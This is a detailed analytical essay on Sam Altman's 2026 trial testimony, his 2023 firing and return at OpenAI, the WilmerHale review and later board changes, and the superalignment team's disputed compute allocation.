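Altman took the stand on 12 May. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so." Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied. He told the court that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

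Altman said of his firing that there had been "misunderstandings" and added, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He described his removal as an "incredible betrayal" that was very public and very painful. When the directors told him of their decision, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and called this "a terrible way to execute it", according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). They replied that it was too late to stop.

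His denial went further than most of his answers to Farrow and Marantz. He deserves some credit for committing himself under oath, when a false answer could have had legal consequences and Musk was asking the court to remove him.

Altman's denial is about intent, whereas the board's 2023 announcement accused him only of a lack of candour. Someone can leave directors badly informed without trying to deceive them, by forgetting things, hoping a problem will go away, or telling them what he wishes were true. The announcement and Altman's testimony could therefore both be accurate. He contradicts McCauley more directly, because she spoke of lies.

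"Misunderstandings" could explain the GPT-4 enhancements, if Altman spoke loosely about what the safety panel had approved, but it does not explain the launch of ChatGPT, where Toner's complaint was that he had said nothing. According to Wang's page, which carries CNN's report of the cross-examination, Altman was not aware of some of the specific accusations. That may be true of complaints that executives had made behind his back, but by May 2026 he had been through a long fact-check with The New Yorker, so he must have known about many of the others.

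Molo and Musk's other lawyers used the directors' testimony as part of a broader argument that nobody should trust Altman with a charity. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that they also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including Stripe, Helion and the chip company Cerebras.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Each of his claims had a statute of limitations, a legal deadline that can start to run once a person knows, or should know, about the alleged wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, Musk knew or should have known about OpenAI's shift towards profit years before he sued in 2024. The jury's finding was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it the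 same day and dismissed the claims.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form and never reached the allegations. They did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board or whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. Headlines saying that the jury sided with Altman are correct about who won, but a reader could easily take them to mean that jurors had believed him over Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever.

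A victory for Musk would also not have settled whether the directors had good reasons to fire Altman. A jury could have found that OpenAI misused charitable assets and still thought the directors' reasons were poor, or believed all of their testimony and found that OpenAI owed Musk nothing.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. He then wrote that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict does not support that claim. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. An appeal over the deadline would depend on what Musk knew and when, not on what Altman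 told his directors.

Within days of the verdict, another magistrate judge ordered that the plaintiffs in a group of copyright cases against OpenAI should receive the deposition transcripts of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and a witness who had testified on the company's behalf, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). Those plaintiffs will be looking for admissions about training data, but their lawyers can now also compare Altman's deposition with his testimony to the jury.

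## How Altman regained his job

The directors who fired Altman had the formal power to keep him out. Investors had no vote, so the people who wanted him back could only make his absence more damaging. Within four days, the damage was more than the directors could accept.

### Did Altman accept the firing?

Altman told the jury that he at first accepted the decision. "They asked me to come back the next morning," he said, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He was so upset that he almost refused, but he thought the company was in danger and was willing to "run back into a burning building". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that his main condition was for the old directors to leave and be replaced by a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me".

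Farrow and Marantz report that Altman started organising almost at once. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Altman flew home to San Francisco on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". At six each evening he stopped for a round of Negronis and told the others to relax, but he also said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Farrow and Marantz also report that Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, encouraged him to use social media, and that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. thezvi thinks this account doesn't fit Altman's story that he was ready to leave until other people fought back.

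The two accounts conflict less than they might seem to, because Altman's acceptance may have lasted only one night. On the Friday he posted that he "loved" his time at OpenAI, which reads like a goodbye. The twelve-hour days don't establish what he was working on, since he could have spent some of those hours planning a new company or taking the calls a famous person gets after losing a job. The article does make clear that Altman didn't just wait at home while his friends won the job back for him.

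Altman also told the jury he doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing, since the directors had invited him back so soon. This argument is weak, because a board can distrust a chief executive and still want him back if the company is about to collapse without him.

It is also unclear how firm the invitation was. Press reports on Saturday said that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, but a deadline passed without a deal and on Sunday they hired someone else. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and Altman's allies had good reason to make his return look inevitable. If the reports were accurate, the board was already yielding two days before the employees' letter.

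### Microsoft's subsidiary

By Saturday Altman also had the option of going to Microsoft. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* describes a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that Nadella forwarded to Altman that day. Smith wrote that Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". The legal work was done, and the papers could be filed as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft was ready to take in OpenAI's whole team, at a cost it estimated at roughly $25 billion, and Altman replied "kk" to the message.

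Nadella gave nearly the same figure in court, according to The American Bazaar. The sum was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI and came to more than $30 million for each of about 770 employees. Most of it was presumably meant to replace the OpenAI shares that employees would lose by leaving.

Nadella was largely trying to protect Microsoft. He worried that OpenAI employees would leave en masse once Brockman had gone, Courthouse News reports, and he was trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Altman's return to OpenAI would have achieved all this at a much lower cost to Microsoft than hiring everyone.

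Microsoft's plan to employ all of OpenAI's staff helped Altman regain his job. Employees who threaten to resign usually risk their income, so a board can wait to see who means it. With jobs available at Microsoft, OpenAI's staff could make the threat at little risk to themselves, and the directors had to take it seriously.

At about 3 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) wrote that morning that, after a weekend of fruitless talks between Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and the four directors, the saga seemed to be over. It lasted two more days, in part because Microsoft extended its offer to everyone at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Altman was reinstated after that wider offer.

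### The call with Anthropic

The directors had their own alternative, the proposed merger with Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that he first heard of it from Toner, on a call with the other directors. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. Sutskever recalled that they were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what these were, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

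He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was and that none of them was against it, though he could not remember whether anyone had argued for it.

Toner denies both that she arranged the call and that the other directors supported a merger. Her first denial is easier to reconcile with his testimony, because he did not know who had made the first approach. On the second point, either one of them is wrong or they mean different things by "support". Directors who agree to hear a proposal in an emergency might seem supportive to a colleague who hates the idea.

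Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing a short call from two years earlier, and on the day he testified he had trouble remembering which month he left OpenAI. D'Angelo, McCauley and the Amodeis could say more about what each party wanted. Even by Sutskever's account, the directors never had an agreement that would have let them resist the pressure to reinstate Altman.

The merger talks may still have hurt the board. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after a bitter quarrel with Altman, and many of the people who remained had sided with him or at least chosen OpenAI over Anthropic, so a merger under the Amodeis was unlikely to calm them.

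### Toner's remark about the mission

At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

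Toner's position is defensible as a statement about the nonprofit's duties. The company was only a means to the charity's purpose, and the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter already allowed for the mission to continue without the company competing to win. Toner could also argue that a board that must always save the company has no real power over the person running it.

Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI might serve its mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". There was good reason to agree with him, because if OpenAI had collapsed that weekend, most of its researchers would probably have gone on building AI at Microsoft, under Altman, with no charity in charge of them.

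The executives were warning of the company's destruction, which they and their staff would cause by leaving. Toner may have heard this as a threat and refused to give in to it. But to people whose work and savings were in the company, she must have sounded as though she did not mind losing it.

### The board's silence

The directors gave employees no more explanation than they had given Nadella. Meanwhile, McCauley said in a video deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra, the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." She was repeating what others had told the board, so the exact words are uncertain, but Altman's side was plainly talking to the staff when the directors were not.

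The board's silence strengthened each of the other pressures. If employees and investors had known about the Sutskever memo, they might have hesitated before demanding Altman's return. Instead, they were comparing a boss they knew with four directors who would not explain why they had fired him.

Sutskever had not expected employees to care much, which may be why the board had no explanation ready. By Sunday, producing one would have been difficult because most of the screenshots had come from Murati, who was now trying to bring Altman back. If the directors had published her material, she could have told the staff that she did not support how they had used it.

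### Murati between the two sides

By Sunday, Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). The directors therefore had to replace her or let her undo their decision.

The board chose Emmett Shear, reportedly after Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI had turned the job down. Toner announced the appointment to staff on Slack, and dozens of employees said they would resign in response. Shear was replacing a popular executive who was trying to bring Altman back, and he had no time to build support of his own. He promised an investigation into how the firing had come about.

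Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over about fourteen hours around this point, and lawyers showed them at the trial. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the arrangement would not work and that it was time to prepare for "plan b", which was probably the move to Microsoft.

Altman later asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad" and said that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad", which Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists among the highlights of the trial. She also wrote, "Sam this is very bad", and Ortutay and O'Brien report that this line became the subject of countless internet jokes. When Altman asked to join the meeting, she told him that the board did not want him there.

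Press accounts put the "very bad" message at about 2:30 on Monday morning. If that is San Francisco time, the timing is odd, because Nadella had announced more than two hours earlier that Altman was joining Microsoft. Some exhibits in the case seem to use UTC, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November. If these texts also use UTC, Altman was asking at about 6:30 on Sunday evening, when the answer could still change what he did next.

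The texts show that Murati, the board's current or recent appointee, was telling Altman how its discussions were going while he and Nadella negotiated against it. She had also been messaging Nadella since the Friday. This was not necessarily disloyal, because she had made little secret of wanting Altman back, but it meant Altman could ask her about the directors' discussions while they were trying to bargain with him.

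Toner took a less generous view of Murati. She testified that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. Toner evidently thought Murati could have decided the outcome. She may have been right, because Murati had the staff's trust and had seen the conduct the memo described. If Murati had told employees on Friday what she had told Sutskever, some would probably have waited for more facts.

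At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said she had acted quickly once she realised that the board's decision could be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. She has an interest in believing this, because it makes her the person who saved OpenAI. But it fits what she was reported to be doing on the Sunday, and it would explain why she worked so hard for Altman's return despite her serious complaints about him.

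### The share sale

Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. In October 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital, founded by Josh Kushner, had led a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so the offer gave employees a rare chance to sell theirs. According to Fortune (2023), the price valued the company at $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation at which Thrive had invested nearly $130 million earlier that year.

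Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that Thrive and its partners planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. An even split of $1 billion among the staff would have been about $1.3 million each. The real distribution would have been very uneven, because other investors could also sell and some employees had far more shares than others.

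According to the newsletter commentary *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, Farrow and Marantz write that Thrive put the deal on hold and implied it would close only if Altman came back. The commentary calls the deal an $86 billion investment, but $86 billion was the value of the whole company. By the article's account, employees who wanted to sell shares had a direct reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him.

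Fortune's account of Kushner is gentler. Lightcap made his first call on the Friday to Kushner, expecting a panicked investor demanding explanations, but Kushner's priority was not his investment. That may well describe the first conversation, but it reveals little about what Thrive did once employees began threatening to leave.

Thrive could have put pressure on people without planning to. No sensible buyer would have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company that might have no staff by the end of the week, so Thrive would have had to pause the sale even if Kushner had been indifferent to Altman. He wasn't indifferent, and Thrive's existing stake would also have lost value, but employees could have worked out for themselves that Altman's absence would probably lower the price.

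### Sutskever signs the letter

The employees' letter on Monday combined these separate interests into one demand. The signers threatened to join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless every current director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Of about 770 employees, 745 signed, so the directors could keep control of OpenAI only if they accepted losing almost all its staff.

Sutskever was one of the directors whose resignation the letter demanded. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he told the jury he had backtracked and signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Wang, he later voted for Altman's return and said he regretted the decision to remove him.

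His other testimony makes this explanation fairly convincing. His colleagues had considered two alternatives, a merger he did not want and a collapse, raised in a remark by Toner, that he thought would betray the mission. By Monday, Altman's return was the only available outcome that would keep OpenAI intact.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested another motive in the deposition, asking whether Sutskever had been worried on the Saturday about losing his shares in the company. "I was not concerned," Sutskever answered. Given the size of his stake, it is hard to fully trust that answer. But saving the company and saving his shares required the same decision, so his actions that week can't show which mattered more to him.

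Sutskever switched sides without changing his view of Altman. He later confirmed the memo under oath, and the regrets he described were about the removal and its consequences. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were still three of the four directors, so his vote did not settle the matter. But his switch left them without the only director who worked at OpenAI and could claim to speak for its researchers.

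### What 745 signatures show

The letter is very good evidence that OpenAI's staff would not work for the existing board, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, even though they had supplied and written the most detailed internal case against him.

Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who testified about the test in India, also wanted Altman back without endorsing him. OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had drawn her to the company, and after his return she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Her position made sense because the safety teams would work for an ordinary company if everyone moved to Microsoft, while OpenAI under Altman would at least still have a nonprofit overseeing it.

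Other employees had reasons to sign that had little to do with safety or Altman. Some wanted the share sale to go ahead. Others were presumably angry at how the board had behaved, or did not want their team to break up. Employees could sign without resigning, and Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who resigned.

The order in which people signed also affects how well the letter measures staff opinion. Roughly a fifth of the staff signed only after most of their colleagues had. By the end only about 25 people had not signed, few enough for their absence to be noticeable. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She is hardly neutral, since the letter demanded her resignation. Still, nobody held a secret ballot, which would have been a better test of opinion.

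Money and fear don't explain all of the support for Altman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They gave up something for Altman when they could not know that he would win, which is stronger evidence of loyalty than signing the letter. But they were four people, and we can't tell from the letter how many of the other signers would have done the same.

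Almost none of the signers can have known what the directors knew, so we can't infer from the letter whether employees would have accepted the firing if the board had explained it. Some might have decided that the incidents in the memo were too small to justify firing him, as some readers of the article later did.

### Tuesday

By Tuesday the negotiation was mostly about who would replace the directors, and Altman was trading names with Microsoft's executives by text message, GeekWire reports. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had the votes to refuse, but they no longer had Sutskever's support, a merger partner, or a chief executive whom the staff would follow. Late that night they agreed to Altman's return in exchange for conditions on the new board and an inquiry into the affair. The share sale soon resumed, and Thrive and its partners expected to close it in December.

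## The new board, the law firm's inquiry and the critics' departures

Altman got his job back in the settlement of 21 November, but not his seat on the board. Brockman returned on the same terms. The old directors had conceded almost everything else, so the deal's value to them depended on who joined the new board and how seriously it investigated.

### Choosing Taylor and Summers

When Gordon (2023) reported the deal in Fortune, it was still an "agreement in principle". About a week later, OpenAI confirmed that Taylor would chair an initial board of three, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Microsoft would send an observer without a vote.

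Jurors at the trial saw the texts in which Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed board candidates. Courthouse News places these texts after Altman's reinstatement, but GeekWire dates them to 21 November, which would mean he was helping to choose his supervisors while still negotiating his return.

The Microsoft executives discussed more than a dozen names. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Scott also suggested himself, not quite seriously, and Nadella gave the message a thumbs-down.

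By evening, Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given his conversations with him. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

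GeekWire describes the three-person board as Altman's proposal, though his texts seem to show him settling for a compromise. The old directors also had to agree. Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Gizmodo calls the two new directors "Altman allies", which seems too strong for Summers in November 2023. But Altman had spoken to Summers before the appointment, and Altman had a say in choosing the men who would investigate him. In his message to staff a week later, he thanked both men for putting "their lives on hold" during the crisis.

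Two members of the new board also had business reasons to want a stable OpenAI. Taylor's start-up Sierra and D'Angelo's Quora both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, a March 2024 Associated Press story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Such ties don't necessarily make a director compliant, since D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman.

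Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition, in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the new directors, Taylor and Summers. His answer carries some weight because he wrote the memos. But he had left the board when they joined it, and when the lawyer asked about the integrity of their investigation, he said he had been too far removed to judge.

Musk's lawyers argued that the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. It seems to have ignored most of them. Of the people GeekWire names, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, later became a director. Microsoft may have had more success keeping people off the board, as neither Greene nor Gordon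 joined.

None of Nadella's candidates had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him why, he said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Summers fitted that description. Fortune (2025) reports that his backers nominated him for his ties to Wall Street and Washington. Rosie Campbell worried that the new directors knew less about safety than the old ones. Her worry was well founded, because the people discussing candidates had not been looking for that knowledge.

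### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the inquiry. They interviewed several law firms and in December 2023 chose WilmerHale, a large American firm, with Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin to conduct the inquiry.

OpenAI published the outcome in March 2024, three months after hiring WilmerHale. OpenAI said the firm had examined the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, and others it identified itself. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the firm had interviewed him, and Taylor and Summers wrote that Toner and McCauley had provided "ample input".

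The public saw only a summary, which contained four main findings:

- The board's announcement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him. They did not act out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
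- They acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the discretion to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The inquiry's outcome was more favorable to the old directors than the headlines about "full confidence" in Altman suggested. Their announcement had accused him of not being consistently candid, and WilmerHale accepted that this was their real reason for firing him. Taylor went a little further, telling reporters that the directors had "acted in good faith". But the summary contains no finding on whether Altman had been candid, and WilmerHale could have confirmed what the directors believed without deciding whether they were right.

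The finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" his removal is also weak. A board rarely has to fire its chief executive. Somebody could believe every accusation in the Sutskever memos and still think the directors could have warned Altman instead. It would have been more useful to know whether a careful board could have kept relying on what he told it.

The criticism of the directors' procedure is the one best supported by evidence from outside the review. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had not spoken to the people named in his memo, and Altman had never seen the allegations, so he could not answer them.

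The finding on product safety is about the directors' motives. Toner described them similarly when she left the board, writing that she and her colleagues "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported. In the same post, she said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, a sentence Public Citizen's letter later quoted. She has also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. That complaint is compatible with the finding if WilmerHale treated it as a question of trust.

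Taylor and Summers went further than this finding in The Economist in 2024, in reply to an article by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. That is a judgement about how serious the concerns were, whereas the published finding covers only why the directors acted. Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They were well placed to judge how he treated them, but he had just lost his job over his candour and was under investigation for part of that time, so he had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

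On the committee's recommendation, the board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that the two men were the right leaders, which means D'Angelo now backed a chief executive he had voted to fire. D'Angelo was in an awkward position because the WilmerHale inquiry covered his own conduct in November and he sat on the board that received its findings.

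Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. He apologised for not handling a dispute with a former board member, presumably Toner, "with more grace and care". He complained that "people with an agenda" were leaking information to harm the company.

OpenAI announced changes to its governance on the same day. It strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added board committees and set up a hotline on which employees and contractors could report problems anonymously. An employee who knew of a breach like the one in India could now report it there instead of approaching a director who was leaving a meeting. The changes did less to address the old directors' main complaint, which was about what Altman said to people in private.

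### A review without a written report

Farrow and Marantz give a much less favourable account of the review. According to thezvi's summary, Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the promised investigation of his past conduct. The summary says the pair looked only at narrow claims about possible crimes and wanted a way to "acquit" him. thezvi concludes that the investigation was "mostly fake".

OpenAI described a much broader inquiry, and its summary does not mention crimes. The two accounts might both be partly right. WilmerHale could have gathered material on Altman's management in general while the committee asked it to decide only whether anything required his removal. The number of documents does not show how broad the inquiry was, because a firm can read 30,000 of them to answer a narrow question.

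Calling the inquiry "mostly fake" seems too harsh, because one designed only to clear Altman probably would not have confirmed that the board's accusation honestly stated its reasons for firing him. But OpenAI published the summary, and outsiders have nothing from WilmerHale to compare with it.

According to the article, WilmerHale gave its findings in oral briefings and wrote no report. The Associated Press wrote in 2024 that OpenAI "did not release the full report", which implies that a report existed. OpenAI's announcement, which says only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", fits the article better. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that they were shocked by how little the company disclosed.

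Lawyers sometimes prefer oral briefings because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a written report. No source shows that this was OpenAI's reason. A director who joined later could not read the findings and, without a new briefing, had to rely on the public summary or colleagues' memories.

Altman told the reporters he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received the briefings. "That's an absolute, outright lie," said a person the article describes as having direct knowledge of the situation. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and must have heard its conclusions, so the disagreement is presumably about the directors who came after them. In March 2024, OpenAI said the two-man committee had expressed confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings", but did not say this of anyone else.

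This dispute would be easier to settle than most in the article, because each director knows whether they had a briefing and OpenAI could publish the dates. If even one director had no briefing, Altman's statement was wrong. It would be a lie only if he knew it was wrong, and he had stated it only as his belief. The unnamed person may have had evidence of what Altman knew, but the quoted passage contains none.

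### Who was forced out and who left

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement. Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley resigned, while Fortune describes her and Toner as "ousted". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the two women agreed to leave, but only after nearly the whole staff had demanded it. Altman publicly thanked them for "investing a huge amount of effort" in the solution. Toner wished the staff and the three new directors well in a statement that did not mention Altman. She said she would continue her work on AI policy and safety.

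Sutskever left the board and later the company, for different reasons. He lost his board seat under pressure from a letter he had signed himself, but he kept his job at first. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI. In March 2024 Altman still hoped to keep working with him, but declined to tell reporters what Sutskever's position was.

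Sutskever left the company that May. He said in his deposition that he had "a big new vision" which felt better suited to a new company, and he founded Safe Superintelligence the same year. There is no evidence that OpenAI dismissed him. His explanation is probably true, but he also had reason to consider leaving because OpenAI would not confirm his role as chief scientist.

Murati became chief technology officer again when Altman returned. She left later in 2024 and began building her own AI company. The accounts of her departure don't describe it as a dismissal either.

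Josh Kushner's call about her reputation came after she had left, so it can't explain her departure. In the passage thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz write that he praised her leadership before making "what seemed to be a veiled threat". In the reply they print, his representative complained of missing context but did not deny the words.

Readers do not know what Kushner said next or what Murati had said to him, and that context could change the meaning considerably. A friend might pass on unpleasant gossip in much the same terms. But his firm had a large stake in OpenAI, and Murati was about to compete with OpenAI for researchers and investors, so she could reasonably have felt threatened even if he meant to be kind.

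thezvi remarks that a leader would want to be unaware of such a call, as Altman said he was, but that is suspicion rather than evidence. Kushner had enough money at stake to call Murati without anyone asking him to.

Jan Leike and Sutskever, who led the superalignment team together, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and he soon joined Anthropic. Of the five critics, he most clearly cited safety in public as a reason for leaving.

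Leike also raised a familiar accusation against Altman after Altman's return. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported Altman's plan for a chip company that would need five to seven trillion dollars, which is how many employees learned of it. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the plan.

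"Looped in" does not mean "approved", so Altman's words could have been literally true but misleading. If Leike's message survives, it would be better evidence than most of the stories in the article, because he wrote it at the time and has given his account on the record. It would show that Leike, a senior safety researcher, objected during the WilmerHale review to how Altman had described the role of Leike's team.

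### A fifth of the computing power

Farrow and Marantz also cite Leike's account of a broken promise about the superalignment team. Altman had at one point talked of endowing a prize for alignment research. In several meetings in the spring of 2023, he no longer mentioned the prize and argued instead for a team inside OpenAI.

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised the group "20% of the compute we've secured to date", referring to the processing power needed to train and study AI models. The New Yorker estimates that this share could have been worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI warned in the announcement that without a solution to alignment, AGI might lead to human extinction. Leike told the reporters that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

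Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually had one to two percent of OpenAI's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the company's worst chips.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the middle of 2023, whereas the insiders were describing a share of everything the company had, which kept growing. Growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the total would have had to increase tenfold for the full promise to equal two percent of it, and the team existed for less than a year. But OpenAI had set the team a four-year goal, so it could have planned to supply most of the computing power later.

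Murati's reported answer makes both explanations less plausible. When Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. She did not say that the computing power was coming or that he had miscalculated his share.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the denial comes directly after a sentence about the researchers' belief that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and it may apply only to that belief. The quoted passage contains no denial of the one to two percent figure, which comes from four unnamed people and could be checked against the company's records of how it allocated its machines.

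Murati was among the critics and supplied most of the evidence that Altman misled people, but in this episode she told a safety researcher to accept that the company would not keep its word. The passage does not establish who decided how much computing power the team would get. As chief executive, Altman was responsible for the promise, but he was not the only manager who let it lapse.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in 2024. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of the trial, Campbell said she learned at the end of that year that OpenAI would close both her AGI Readiness team and the superalignment team. The superalignment team had almost certainly closed by then, since its two leaders had left in May. She may have been speaking imprecisely, or the reporter may have conflated two events.

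The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It was especially concerned about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work.

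On cross-examination, a lawyer asked her whether developing AI required enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman's defenders would answer that a lab without the most capable models has little influence over how others build them. Both points have merit, but neither explains why OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power.

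Some of a team's work can continue after the team closes, and according to roon, OpenAI still had a large alignment team in 2026. The closures are better evidence that the company changed how it organised and prioritised this work than that it stopped doing it. Gizmodo's summary of the article links the closures to a wider change of culture after the Blip, when slogans on merchandise around the offices replaced a cautious approach to AGI.

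### The board since 2024

The board has grown from three members to about eleven since the settlement, if nobody has left since the latest appointments.

| When | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever |
| March 2024 | Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | |
| Between then and May 2026 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi | Larry Summers, Fidji Simo |
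| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | |

D'Angelo, one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, is the only board member who has served throughout. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a matter unrelated to Altman. Of the two men who oversaw the WilmerHale review, only Taylor is still on the board.

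In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent of the company, and Farrow and Marantz write that all but one of its directors also sat on the for-profit board. Most of the foundation's directors therefore also have to consider the interests of a company with shareholders, while the 2023 directors could say that they answered only to the charity.

Two of the newest directors run banks, Vélez at Nubank and Vince at BNY. They joined as OpenAI was considering a 2027 stock-market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

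Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the integrity of the WilmerHale review could create "a need for another investigation". As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced one. Directors preparing to take a company public have a reason to avoid reopening the question of their chief executive's honesty, but also a reason to settle it beforehand, because investors may ask about it.

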